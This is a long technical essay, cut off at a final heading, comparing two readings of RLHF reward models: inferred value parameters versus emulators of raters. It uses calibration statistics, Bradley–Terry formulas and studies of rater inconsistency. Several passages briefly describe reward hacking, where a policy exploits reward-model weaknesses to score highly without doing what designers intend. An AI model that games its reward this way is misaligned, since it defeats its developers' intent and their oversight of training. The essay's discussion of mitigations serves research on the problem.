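# Is a reward model an inferred parameter or an emulator of human judgment?

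## Reward models, simulators, emulators and calibration parameters

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI output for a given prompt. Developers of language models usually train one on human comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a neural network learns to give the marked answers higher scores. The developers then use these scores in place of human judgments to train another model to write answers that score well. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one stage in a longer sequence of training methods. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the stage that deals largely with style and with preferences too subtle to quantify.

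Engineers agree fairly well on how to compute a reward model's score, but less on what it measures. The network may be estimating how much raters value different things, using choices that reveal those values imperfectly, or it may only be forecasting which answer a rater would pick. The statistics of computer experiments, a field that grew up around scientific simulations that take a lot of computation, has separate names and tools for these two kinds of object. A calibration parameter is an unknown quantity inside a simulation that statisticians infer from observations of the world. An emulator is a statistical approximation to the simulation that takes little computation to run.

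### How a reward model is made and used

Engineers usually start with a language model already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. For each prompt, they draw two answers, commonly from that same model, and show both to a rater, whose comparisons supply the training data. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The rater preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. That preference is one bit of data, and it doesn't show whether the rater cared about the name, the added caution or the fuller reply.

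To turn such bits into scores, engineers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and attach a small linear layer in its place. The new layer maps the model's internal state at the end of the answer to a single number, $r(q,a)$, for prompt $q$ and answer $a$. No rater ever supplies that number, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

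$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,a)}}{e^{r(q,a)} + e^{r(q,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(q,a) - r(q,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equivalently, the log odds of preferring $a$ to $b$ (the logarithm of the chance of choosing $a$ divided by the chance of choosing $b$) equal $a$'s score minus $b$'s. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its predictions. It also assumes that each answer has a single score that stays the same whichever answer it is compared with.

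Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the rater chose $a^+$ over $a^-$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(q,a^+) - r(q,a^-)\big)$$

This comes to 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so the pairs that the network ranks wrongly affect the weights most. If engineers freeze the language model and fit only the final layer, training is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features, as Liu and colleagues show. In practice they train the whole network, and Lambert reports that they most commonly make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting.

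The finished reward model scores new answers without taking up any rater's time. The policy, which is the AI system in training, writes answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(q,a)\big] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the fine-tuned model at the start of the pipeline, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Liu and colleagues warn that without this penalty, the policy may drift far from the reference model and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

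Rewards can also come from sources other than a network of this kind. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers trained reward models, rule-based rewards that check things such as format and correctness, and language models that act as judges. Lambert also describes models that score each step of a chain of reasoning or predict whether the final answer will be correct. The Bradley–Terry network fitted to human comparisons is still the standard case, and it is the one in which a human choice comes between the data and whatever the designers want scored.

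### Simulators and emulators

MUCM's *Definition of Term*, the glossary of a research project on uncertainty in complex models, defines a simulator as a representation of a real-world system, usually in the form of a computer program. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, treats it simply as a function from inputs to outputs. Simulators are often hard to work with because they take so long to run. Wilkinson's *Bayesian Calibration of Expensive Multivariate Computer Experiments* uses a climate model from the University of Victoria that needs about two weeks of computer time for each run. The analysis used 47 runs, or nearly two years of computing, for a version of the model with only two unknown inputs.

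According to MUCM, an emulator gives a probabilistic prediction of what the simulator would produce for any input, even one it hasn't been run on. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) describes how statisticians build one. They choose inputs spread across the space of possibilities, run the simulator on each, and fit a statistical model to the resulting pairs of inputs and outputs. They then check the model's predictions and, if these are poor, run the simulator on more inputs. The model is traditionally a Gaussian process, a flexible distribution over functions whose uncertainty grows with distance from the known runs.

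All this treats the simulator as a black box. An emulator of a climate simulator predicts the simulator's output, not the atmosphere's behavior, and need not contain any physics. If the simulator is wrong about the atmosphere, a perfect emulator reproduces the mistake.

### Calibration in Kennedy and O'Hagan's sense

Calibration uses measurements to estimate a simulator's unknown inputs. In MUCM's example, forecasters want to predict where a pollutant will spread. Their simulator needs the location and quantity of the release and the speed and direction of the wind, any of which may be uncertain. From measurements of the pollutant at a few places, they can infer plausible values for these inputs, then use those values to predict pollutant levels where no one has measured.

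Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave this practice the form that much later work follows. In the notation now usual,

$$z(x) = \eta(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $z(x)$ is an observation under conditions $x$, which an experimenter can set or measure. The simulator $\eta$ has an unknown setting $\theta$, called the calibration parameter. The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ is the systematic gap that remains between reality and the simulator at the best setting of $\theta$, and $\varepsilon$ is measurement noise. The original equation also multiplies the simulator by an unknown factor $\rho$, but Sung and Tuo note in *A review on computer model calibration* that most later papers set it to 1.

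When the simulator $\eta$ takes a lot of computation to run, an emulator takes its place. In the original framework, emulators and parameters therefore do different jobs in the same equation, and an analysis may need a parameter but no emulator, as in one of Kennedy and O'Hagan's own examples. It concerns the 1993 accident at the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia, after which investigators had 695 measurements of radioactive ruthenium on the ground. The simulator was a simple model of a drifting plume, which Vaidyanathan (2014) explains in *Bayesian calibration of computer models* ran quickly enough for the analysis to treat it as a known function. The calibration parameter consisted of two numbers, the logarithm of the source term (the size of the release) and the velocity at which the material settled. Kennedy and O'Hagan fitted the model to between 10 and 25 of the measurements and compared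 its predictions with 670 others.

The discrepancy $\delta$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ need separate terms because repeating a measurement averages out noise but not discrepancy. A plume model that ignores a hill will be wrong in much the same way at neighbouring spots, however often anyone measures there. Wilkinson describes the assumption that observations equal the simulator's prediction plus independent noise as common but incorrect. However, a flexible discrepancy term can compensate for a wrong $\theta$, and Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) found that only meaningful prior knowledge resolves this confounding.

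### Physical and tuning parameters

Some calibration parameters have a true value outside the model. MUCM's *Discussion* of the "best input" gives the example of the acceleration due to gravity, which is 9.81 metres per second squared at the Earth's surface. O'Hagan calls these physical parameters. Tuning parameters are settings that modellers adjust until the model fits, and nobody is much interested in their "true" values. They often stand in for a process too complicated or too poorly understood to model. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a chapter of Gramacy's textbook on surrogate models, mentions the mesh size of a computation as an artificial setting of this kind, but then uses the two terms interchangeably. That may do little harm when the goal is to predict the next measurement, but it does a lot when someone wants to know what the fitted number means.

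You can't tell which kind a parameter is from its name. Wilkinson imagines a simulator of ocean circulation with a parameter for viscosity, which a laboratory could measure. Because the simulator is imperfect, the laboratory's value may give worse predictions than a fitted value. The fitted value is still called "viscosity", but it is now whatever number makes this particular simulator work. Li and Xiong (2026) make the same point formally in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*. The best-fitting value need not equal the true physical value, and predictions based on it may be unreliable beyond the range of the data.

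O'Hagan therefore ties the distinction to the modeller's purpose. Modellers who want to predict reality under conditions like those already observed can handle discrepancy fairly easily. Those who want the true value of a physical parameter, or predictions under new conditions, have to think hard about how their simulator is wrong.

### Two ways to cast the roles

With a human rater in the scheme, there are two natural ways to assign the parts.

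| Role | Parameter reading | Emulator reading |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The rater's choice behaviour | The intended value, meaning the quality the designers want scored; the network does not model it |
| Simulator | The human choice model, such as the Bradley–Terry formula | The rater |
| Conditions $x$ | The prompt and the two answers | The prompt and the two answers |
| Calibration parameter $\theta$ | The reward function | None |
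| Emulator | None needed, since the formula is cheap to evaluate | The network |
| Recorded comparisons | Observations of reality | Runs of the simulator |
| Discrepancy | Whatever the choice model leaves out | The gap between the rater's answers and the intended value |
| Noise | Chance variation in the rater's choices | Randomness in the simulator's output |

On the parameter reading, a value function lies behind the rater's choices, and the network is an estimate of it. A human choice model is the assumed rule that links what a person values to what they choose. Here that rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability of a choice from a reward function and a pair of answers. The discrepancy is everything about the choices that the formula misses, such as a habit of favouring whichever answer appears first on the screen. In its strongest form, this reading treats the reward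 function as a physical parameter, a fact about the rater that a model can get right or wrong. If the reward function were instead treated as a tuning parameter, the setting at which Bradley–Terry fits best, little would separate the parameter reading from its rival, because neither would claim anything about what lies behind the choices.

If we read a reward model as an emulator, the human rater is the expensive procedure being emulated, each comparison is a run of that procedure, and the network predicts the results of runs nobody paid for. The Bradley–Terry formula remains as a convenient last step that turns two numbers into a probability. Climate scientists use emulators for a similar reason, since each run of a full climate simulator takes a lot of computing time. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives the examples of a physician reviewing a drafted clinical note and a lawyer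 verifying a brief, both costly enough that practitioners often optimize a cheap surrogate instead.

Published accounts of RLHF mix the language of inference with the language of emulation, sometimes within a paragraph. Liu and colleagues present the reward as a latent utility to infer from comparisons, but they also call the fitted model a surrogate objective. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) says the reward model is meant to emulate human feedback, and it uses "the true reward function" to mean that feedback itself. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the true "human" reward model its own parameters, which generally lie outside what the network can represent, and describes training a reward model as imitating that human model.

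*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) offers a third mapping, in which the human's intent is the world and the reward model is the simulator. The gap between them is reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing what the designers want. With only two roles, this mapping leaves out the rater, whose answers may depart from the intent. It is also in tension with the same passage's remark that RLHF has no true reward function.

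### Where the analogy is loose

Most work on calibration and emulation assumes a deterministic simulator, which returns the same output whenever it gets the same inputs. But the same rater may choose differently on a second reading, and different raters disagree. Existing statistical methods can handle some of this variation. Sung and Tuo give a version of the simulator with random error whose size depends on the inputs, and Collins and colleagues describe the extra variance term, or "nugget", that lets a Gaussian process allow for such error. A comparison provides less information than a noisy measurement, however, because it returns only one of two labels. The network can at most emulate the probability of a choice, and a single comparison reveals little about that probability. Where a dataset pools many raters, the "simulator" is the whole group, and each run also depends on which rater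 answered.

A more serious mismatch is the size of the unknown. The Tomsk analysis and the climate example each calibrated two numbers, but a reward function assigns a value to every possible answer to every possible prompt. Even with the language model frozen, the final layer has 4,096 weights for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one, going by the feature dimensions that Liu and colleagues list, and engineers normally train the rest of the network too. Sung and Tuo do cover extensions in which the calibration parameter is itself a function. Still, physics supplies nearly all of the plume model, leaving two numbers to be estimated from data, whereas the fixed part of a Bradley–Terry reward model is a single line, and almost everything else has to come from the data and from what the network learned in pretraining.

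Machine learning also uses the word "calibration" in another sense. In *RLHF Deciphered*, a well-calibrated reward model is one that accurately predicts the probability that a human will prefer one output to another. To check this, an engineer could gather the pairs for which the model gives one answer a 70% chance and see whether raters choose that answer about 70% of the time. This probability calibration concerns only the predictions, so an engineer can measure it without any view about what the scores mean. It also isn't sufficient for a good model. If the order of the answers is random, a network that gives every pair a 50% chance has perfect probability calibration but is useless. *How to post-train on a surrogate* uses the word more broadly, calling a surrogate "miscalibrated" when it departs from the true reward.

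Both readings describe the same network, with the same loss, data and scores, but they support different conclusions from those scores. Unlimited comparisons would determine the rater's choice probabilities for the kinds of pairs that the data cover, which is all an emulator aims to predict. The same comparisons might still be consistent with several reward functions, each paired with a different choice model. The readings also differ in what counts as an error. Suppose raters tend to prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth. An emulator that predicts this preference is correct, but an estimate of what the raters value may be badly wrong if the preference comes from haste or ignorance. Fresh comparisons by the same raters can test an emulator, provided they cover the answers it will have to score. Testing an estimate of what lies behind the choices requires some evidence that does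 not depend on the same choice model.

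## The case for reading a reward model as an inferred parameter

Economists and psychologists inferred what people value from their choices long before reward models existed, and the parameter reading treats a reward model as another case of this. On this view, a rater who marks an answer as better is acting on values they already held, and the mark is noisy evidence of those values. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) makes this explicit, describing the score in the Bradley–Terry formula as the "underlying (unknown) reward function used by the annotator".

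### From commuters to chatbots

Random utility theory links values to choices. Suppose a commuter values the bus at $r(\text{bus})$ and the car at $r(\text{car})$. Each morning, influences that a researcher can't see, such as rain or a heavy bag, add a random amount to each option's value, and the commuter takes whichever has the larger total. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that if these random amounts are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of taking the bus is exactly $\sigma(r(\text{bus}) - r(\text{car}))$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, now derived from an account of how someone chooses.

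The economist Daniel McFadden developed such models in the 1970s, and in 1987 John Rust extended them to choices with later consequences, a field now called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this field with inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000. Researchers in both fields observe someone's behaviour, assume that the person is maximizing a reward over time, and infer that reward from the behaviour. Economists mostly want to predict how people will respond to a new policy, while computer scientists want a reward they can use to train a machine. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a model with 360 million parameters. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

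Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace modern RLHF to 2011, when two groups independently proposed inferring an objective from preferences between behaviours. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, this approach doesn't need good demonstrations or rely on people to demonstrate what they would want a machine to do, which they often don't.

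Recent accounts disagree about whether RLHF still belongs to this tradition. Liu and colleagues, who speak of a latent utility, place it there, as do Zeng and colleagues, who describe reward learning as finding a reward that "rationalizes the data". Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces the same history from McFadden onwards but denies that RLHF is an inverse problem in this sense, since it aims to learn a proxy and optimize it rather than to explain anyone's behaviour. Both descriptions lead to the same likelihood, so the mathematics can't settle the disagreement.

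### Bayesian reward inference

Ramachandran and Amir gave inverse reinforcement learning a Bayesian form in 2007. Their method starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on observed behaviour, so the result is a distribution over rewards instead of a single best guess. For a dataset $D$ of $n$ comparisons, in which the rater chose $a_i^+$ over $a_i^-$ for prompt $q_i$, the posterior is

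$$p(r \mid D) = \frac{p(r)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i^+ \text{ preferred to } a_i^- \mid q_i, r)}{p(D)}$$

The prior $p(r)$ is what the analyst believed about the reward before seeing the data. The product is the likelihood, and each factor comes from the human choice model, usually $\sigma(r(q_i,a_i^+) - r(q_i,a_i^-))$. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same rule to demonstrations, with a model of an expert's decisions as the likelihood.

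How much a rater's choices reveal about the reward function depends on the assumed choice model. Suppose there are only two possible reward functions, one that scores answer A a point above answer B and one that scores B a point above A, and the analyst gives each a 50% chance. If the rater picks B, the probability of the second function rises to 73% under the Bradley–Terry formula, and another independent choice of B raises it to 88%. If the analyst instead assumed that raters pick the better answer only 60% of the time, the same two choices would raise it to just 69%.

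Standard reward-model training keeps only the function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the peak of this posterior when the prior is flat. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) recovers more of the posterior by fitting a bell curve around the peak (a Laplace approximation) for the roughly 512 parameters of the final layer, with the language model frozen. It uses the resulting uncertainty to decide which comparisons to request next. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats both the hidden factors behind each answer's score and the final layer's weights as random.

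The parameter reading treats a reward model's uncertainty as uncertainty about the rater's values, rather than about the rater's next answer, as in an emulator. Using Bayesian methods doesn't by itself imply the parameter reading, because a Gaussian-process emulator also starts from a prior over functions.

### What a value function adds to a prediction

One argument for inferring values is that they can guide behaviour in situations no rater has judged. Economists make a similar case for "structural" models, which estimate preferences, over "reduced-form" models, which only summarize behaviour. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had varied little, it was hard to predict the effect of a cut from past behaviour alone. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax,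 then calculated what people would do under other rates. They found that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Rawat and Rust's survey also describes a similar case from robotics. Fu and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged "ant" in two ways and then disabled two of its legs. One method imitated demonstrations and learned a reward that depended on how the original body moved. It failed completely. The other method separated the reward from the movement, which let the ant develop a new crawling gait.

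This argument is weaker for reward models than for economic models. The Danish model described how people own and trade cars, which made it possible to apply the estimated preferences to new tax rates. A Bradley–Terry reward model has almost no such structure. Its scores for unfamiliar answers depend on how well the network generalizes, and an emulator relies on the same network.

The parameter reading helps when the rater is asked a different question. If an answer scores one point and two rivals score zero, the formula gives it a 73% chance of being chosen over either rival alone. The same random utility assumptions give it a 58% chance when the rater chooses among all three. A model fitted only to predict pairwise answers makes no prediction about the three-way choice, so the parameter reading adds a prediction that an experiment could test.

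Another argument is that the Bradley–Terry score is a latent utility by construction, because its only role in the formula is to explain choices. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes the formula as turning comparisons into a single latent scale, and applies it to qualities such as how negative an advertisement is. However, the formula will fit a scale to comparisons of ability, negativity or preference. A successful fit therefore establishes a latent quantity in the model, but doesn't show that the person making the comparisons had such a scale in mind.

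### Subtracting a known error

A reward inferred through a choice model can also exclude known human errors. Suppose answer B is better than answer A by 0.2 in log odds, and the rater adds 0.5 to whichever answer comes first on the screen. A choice model with a separate term for order can keep that 0.5 out of the inferred reward. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this form, in which the log odds equal the difference in scores plus or minus an order effect.

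| Order on screen | Log odds of choosing A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| A first | −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3 | 57% |
| B first | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 | 33% |

When A comes first, the rater picks A, the worse answer, 57% of the time, which is log-odds of about 0.3. An emulator of this rater should predict 57%. Someone inferring a parameter, who knows that coming first adds 0.5 to an answer's log-odds, subtracts 0.5 from 0.3 and reports that B is better by 0.2.

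We can estimate the 0.5 order effect by showing the rater the pair in both orders. The log odds of choosing A are +0.3 when A comes first and −0.7 when B comes first. Their average, −0.2, is the difference in quality, and half the gap between them, 0.5, is the order effect. If the rater sees the pair only with A first, we can't tell from the data whether the rater has this order effect or has none and really does prefer A by 0.3.

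The scores and the order effect can also be separated without swapping every pair. Suppose the rater sees A first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. Adding the log odds of choosing the first-shown answer in each comparison cancels the scores and leaves three times the order effect, or 1.5. Cai and colleagues prove a general condition for this separation, which covers designs that show every pair in only one order.

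The arithmetic uses exact probabilities, which a real study would have to estimate. Estimating the −0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 would require a rater to judge this one pair about 215 times in each order, even if every judgment were independent of the last. In practice, researchers estimate a single order effect for each judge from many different pairs, which assumes that the effect is the same for every pair. That may not be true. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a language model on pairs in both orders and found that it favoured the second statement by about 3.6 percentage points in one study but showed almost no preference for either position in another.

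A common shortcut is to average the two percentages instead of the log odds. In the example this gives 45%, or log odds of −0.19, which is close enough, but the error grows with the order effect. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *OSCAR* that if a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time, averaging the percentages shrinks small differences in quality to about 36% of their true size. In their tests on four datasets, modelling order explicitly improved predictions of unseen judgments, lowering the log loss by 14 to 23%. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, it moved GPT-4 above claude-v1 into first place, which matched the ranking from human votes.

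All these measurements come from language models acting as judges. Cai and colleagues include no order effect in their model of human comparisons, so the 0.5 is an illustration, not an estimate for human raters.

Order effects are also unusually easy to handle, because everyone agrees that an answer's position has nothing to do with its quality, and engineers can randomize it. An emulator of choices averaged over both orders would predict 45% for A and so also rank B higher. The parameter reading is more useful when randomizing can't remove the influence, as with length. The *OSCAR* model estimates a length effect for each judge and sets it to zero when comparing systems. But a rater who favours longer answers may be making a mistake, or may want the extra detail. Engineers can estimate from the comparisons how strongly length affects choices, but someone still has to decide whether that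 influence belongs in the reward.

### A true value or the best fit

In the strong version of the parameter reading, −0.2 is a physical parameter that would be true of this rater even if nobody had fitted a model. In the weak version, it is a tuning parameter, chosen together with 0.5 to make the formula match both rows of the table.

Rawat argues that optimizing preferences doesn't amount to welfare analysis unless the learned reward has a structural interpretation. A developer who says a policy gives people more of what they value therefore needs something like the strong version. The weak version supports only the claim that the policy produces answers with high fitted scores.

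Anyone who holds the strong version also has to explain what the randomness in choices is. In Rust's models, it is a real part of the person's reward that the researcher can't observe. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as error in pursuing the reward. If a rater picks the lower-scoring of two answers 27% of the time, those choices were right for the rater at that moment on Rust's account, but mistakes on Ramachandran and Amir's. Both accounts can yield the same formula, so fitting it doesn't show which one is true. There is also a wider identification problem, because other reward functions can fit the same choices.

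The strong version is harder to defend when a dataset pools many people's comparisons, because there may be no single annotator whose reward function the model recovers. Rawat points out that the fitted score then reflects a rule for aggregating the raters' preferences, and may not match any one rater's values.

### Whether there is a preference to infer

The strong version could fail even for a single rater. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that many annotation answers don't express a stable preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggested that they had no opinion to measure. Later work found that people often construct a preference when asked,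 from whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose one option but rate the rejected one higher.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same patterns in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, and in 20% of these pairs the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, about 17% of ratings on equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words.

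They then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given identical exchanges different scores. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, where the rater had no preference, and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. Four looked like failures of the rating process, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. These proportions are weak evidence about annotation in general, because the researchers had selected the cases for inconsistency. They also classified the cases partly by content, on the view that a greeting gives no basis for a preference, so it is unsurprising that they classed inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes.

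The best-known reply comes from random utility theory, which does not require people to answer the same way every time. A rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, with log odds of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. Even choices that reflect no preference may do limited harm if they are random. If 30% of a rater's choices were coin flips, a true difference of one point would appear as 0.67 and a difference of three points as 1.5. This would distort the scale, but the better answer would still score higher.

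That defence fails if the inconsistency skews in one direction, as it seems to in PluriHarms. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be due to the rating scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which would make consistent annotators look stricter. Still, if unstable answers are also more permissive, collecting more of them won't average out the bias.

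Defenders can also build richer choice models, with separate parameters for each annotator and item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but reply that extra parameters don't remove the need to tell the cases apart. An answer with no preference behind it should be dropped or given less weight, but an answer that depends on wording may still be informative if the wording is held fixed. They also report that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, so inattention doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that filtering or reweighting the data would produce a better reward model.

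The objection is also weaker for the comparisons that most reward models are trained on. Both datasets record scores on a 100-point scale, which a person may use differently from one day to the next, and choosing between two answers avoids that problem. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves think that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The strong version is therefore most plausible when a correct answer is compared with an obvious error, and least plausible for greetings or contested questions of value. The objection is less of a problem for the weak version, because a score can fit the data best without reflecting an underlying preference.

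Asking raters to repeat a small share of their comparisons would help show which parts of a dataset can support the strong version, but it would miss raters who consistently misunderstand the criterion. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the designers meant "emotionally supportive", could pass every consistency check. That rater would have a stable preference to infer, but not the one the designers wanted to measure.

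## The case for reading a reward model as an emulator of human judgment

An emulator only has to predict which answer a rater will pick. It can do this even for a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because a consistent misunderstanding is as predictable as a considered preference.

### Standing in for the rater

The training loss fits the emulator reading because it depends only on the probabilities the network gives to the recorded choices. If raters split 70 to 30 over a pair of answers, the expected loss is lowest when the network gives the majority's choice a 70% probability. That holds whether the minority misread the question, clicked at random or wanted something different. Two networks that make the same predictions have the same loss, so training can't favour the one whose scores are closer to what the raters value. A defender of the parameter reading would point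 out that the same is true of the likelihoods economists use to estimate preferences. But economists get those estimates by also assuming something about how people choose, and an emulator works without that assumption.

Engineers build reward models to reduce the need for human ratings, which also fits the emulator reading. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, gives this reason and describes human ratings as "costly, slow, and inconsistent". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They explain that using human feedback directly as the reward would be "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's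 interactions, and the experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time.

In that early paper, Christiano and colleagues call their network a "reward predictor" in the caption of the main diagram and a "reward function estimate" in the description of the method. The second name sounds like the parameter reading, but they then say that the estimate becomes a "preference-predictor" if we view it as a latent factor behind the human's judgments. They also state the agent's goal without mentioning values. The agent should produce behaviour that the human prefers, with as few queries to the human as possible.

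Other later papers besides *RLHF Deciphered* also use the emulator's vocabulary. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) calls the reward model a "tractable approximation of human preference". *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) treats reward models as "algorithmic annotators" and measures them on the same scale as human ones. These phrases are weak evidence, because few of the papers set out to argue about what a reward model is. *RLHF Deciphered* itself calls RLHF a "cognition-driven" approach, which tries to uncover the objective behind people's behaviour, and contrasts it with the "behaviorist" approach of imitating good examples.

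In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) went further and replaced human raters altogether with a reward model, which they call a "human feedback simulator". They based it on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained it on real human feedback. A smaller reward model then learned from the simulator's choices, so it was an emulator of an emulator. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces this kind of set-up to Gao and colleagues, who in 2023 used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to avoid the expense of human feedback.

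Supporters of the emulator reading can add that a reward model's weights have no meaning outside the fit. Nobody could measure the true value of one weight among billions the way a laboratory can measure the viscosity of water, and two training runs can end with different weights but nearly the same predictions. However, the parameter reading treats the score as the inferred parameter, not the weights. Supporters of the emulator reading therefore also need to show that the score is unnecessary, and they can point to models that predict choices without scoring each answer.

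### From simulator runs to comparisons

The procedure for building an emulator that Collins and colleagues describe has a counterpart in preference collection at every step.

| Step | Computer experiment | Preference collection |
|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs | Spread settings across the input space | Pick prompts and draw pairs of answers |
| Run the simulator | Run the code at each setting | Have a rater compare each pair |
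| Fit | Fit a Gaussian process or similar model | Train the network on the choices |
| Check | Predict runs left out of the fit | Predict comparisons left out of the fit |
| Add runs | Run more settings if predictions are poor | Collect more comparisons, often on the policy's latest answers |

The match is loosest at the first step, because engineers' comparisons usually cluster on answers that a language model is likely to give, instead of spreading across the whole space. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, come closer to the statisticians' practice. In one of their tasks, setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, a few features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the rules, describe each outcome. They draw imaginary outcomes uniformly from plausible ranges of these features, then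 request a preference on the pair for which the current fit is least certain which outcome will be preferred. With simulated preferences, this method needed no more labels than one that compared real outcomes.

For the checking step, Christiano and colleagues trained several networks and held out about 37% of the data from each. They used the held-out comparisons to decide how strongly to regularize the networks. They chose new comparisons by picking the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, although this made performance worse on some tasks.

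Asghari and colleagues had more success with a newer version of the idea. Their baseline collected 200,000 choices between answers from the starting model, fitted a reward model once and then trained the policy. Their own method updated both networks after every 64 choices and used the reward model's uncertainty to select which answers to compare. It matched the baseline with fewer than 20,000 choices. But the simulated rater in these experiments chose exactly according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learning algorithm also assumed. Human raters may not follow that formula, so the reduction could be smaller with them.

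New comparisons are especially useful once the policy has changed, because a network fitted to the old answers may be bad at predicting choices between the new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a substitute that needs no new labels, which is to weight each old comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to produce those two answers than the original model was. If the current policy is three times as likely to produce each answer, the pair counts nine times as much. This makes the network fit the answers the current policy is likely to produce more closely, but it can't supply judgments on kinds of answer that no rater saw.

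The parallel with computer experiments doesn't prove that a reward model is an emulator, because someone estimating preferences would also choose informative questions, hold out data and collect more. But someone building an emulator can stop once it accurately predicts the rater's judgments, while accurate predictions aren't enough for someone estimating the rater's values.

### Doing without a score

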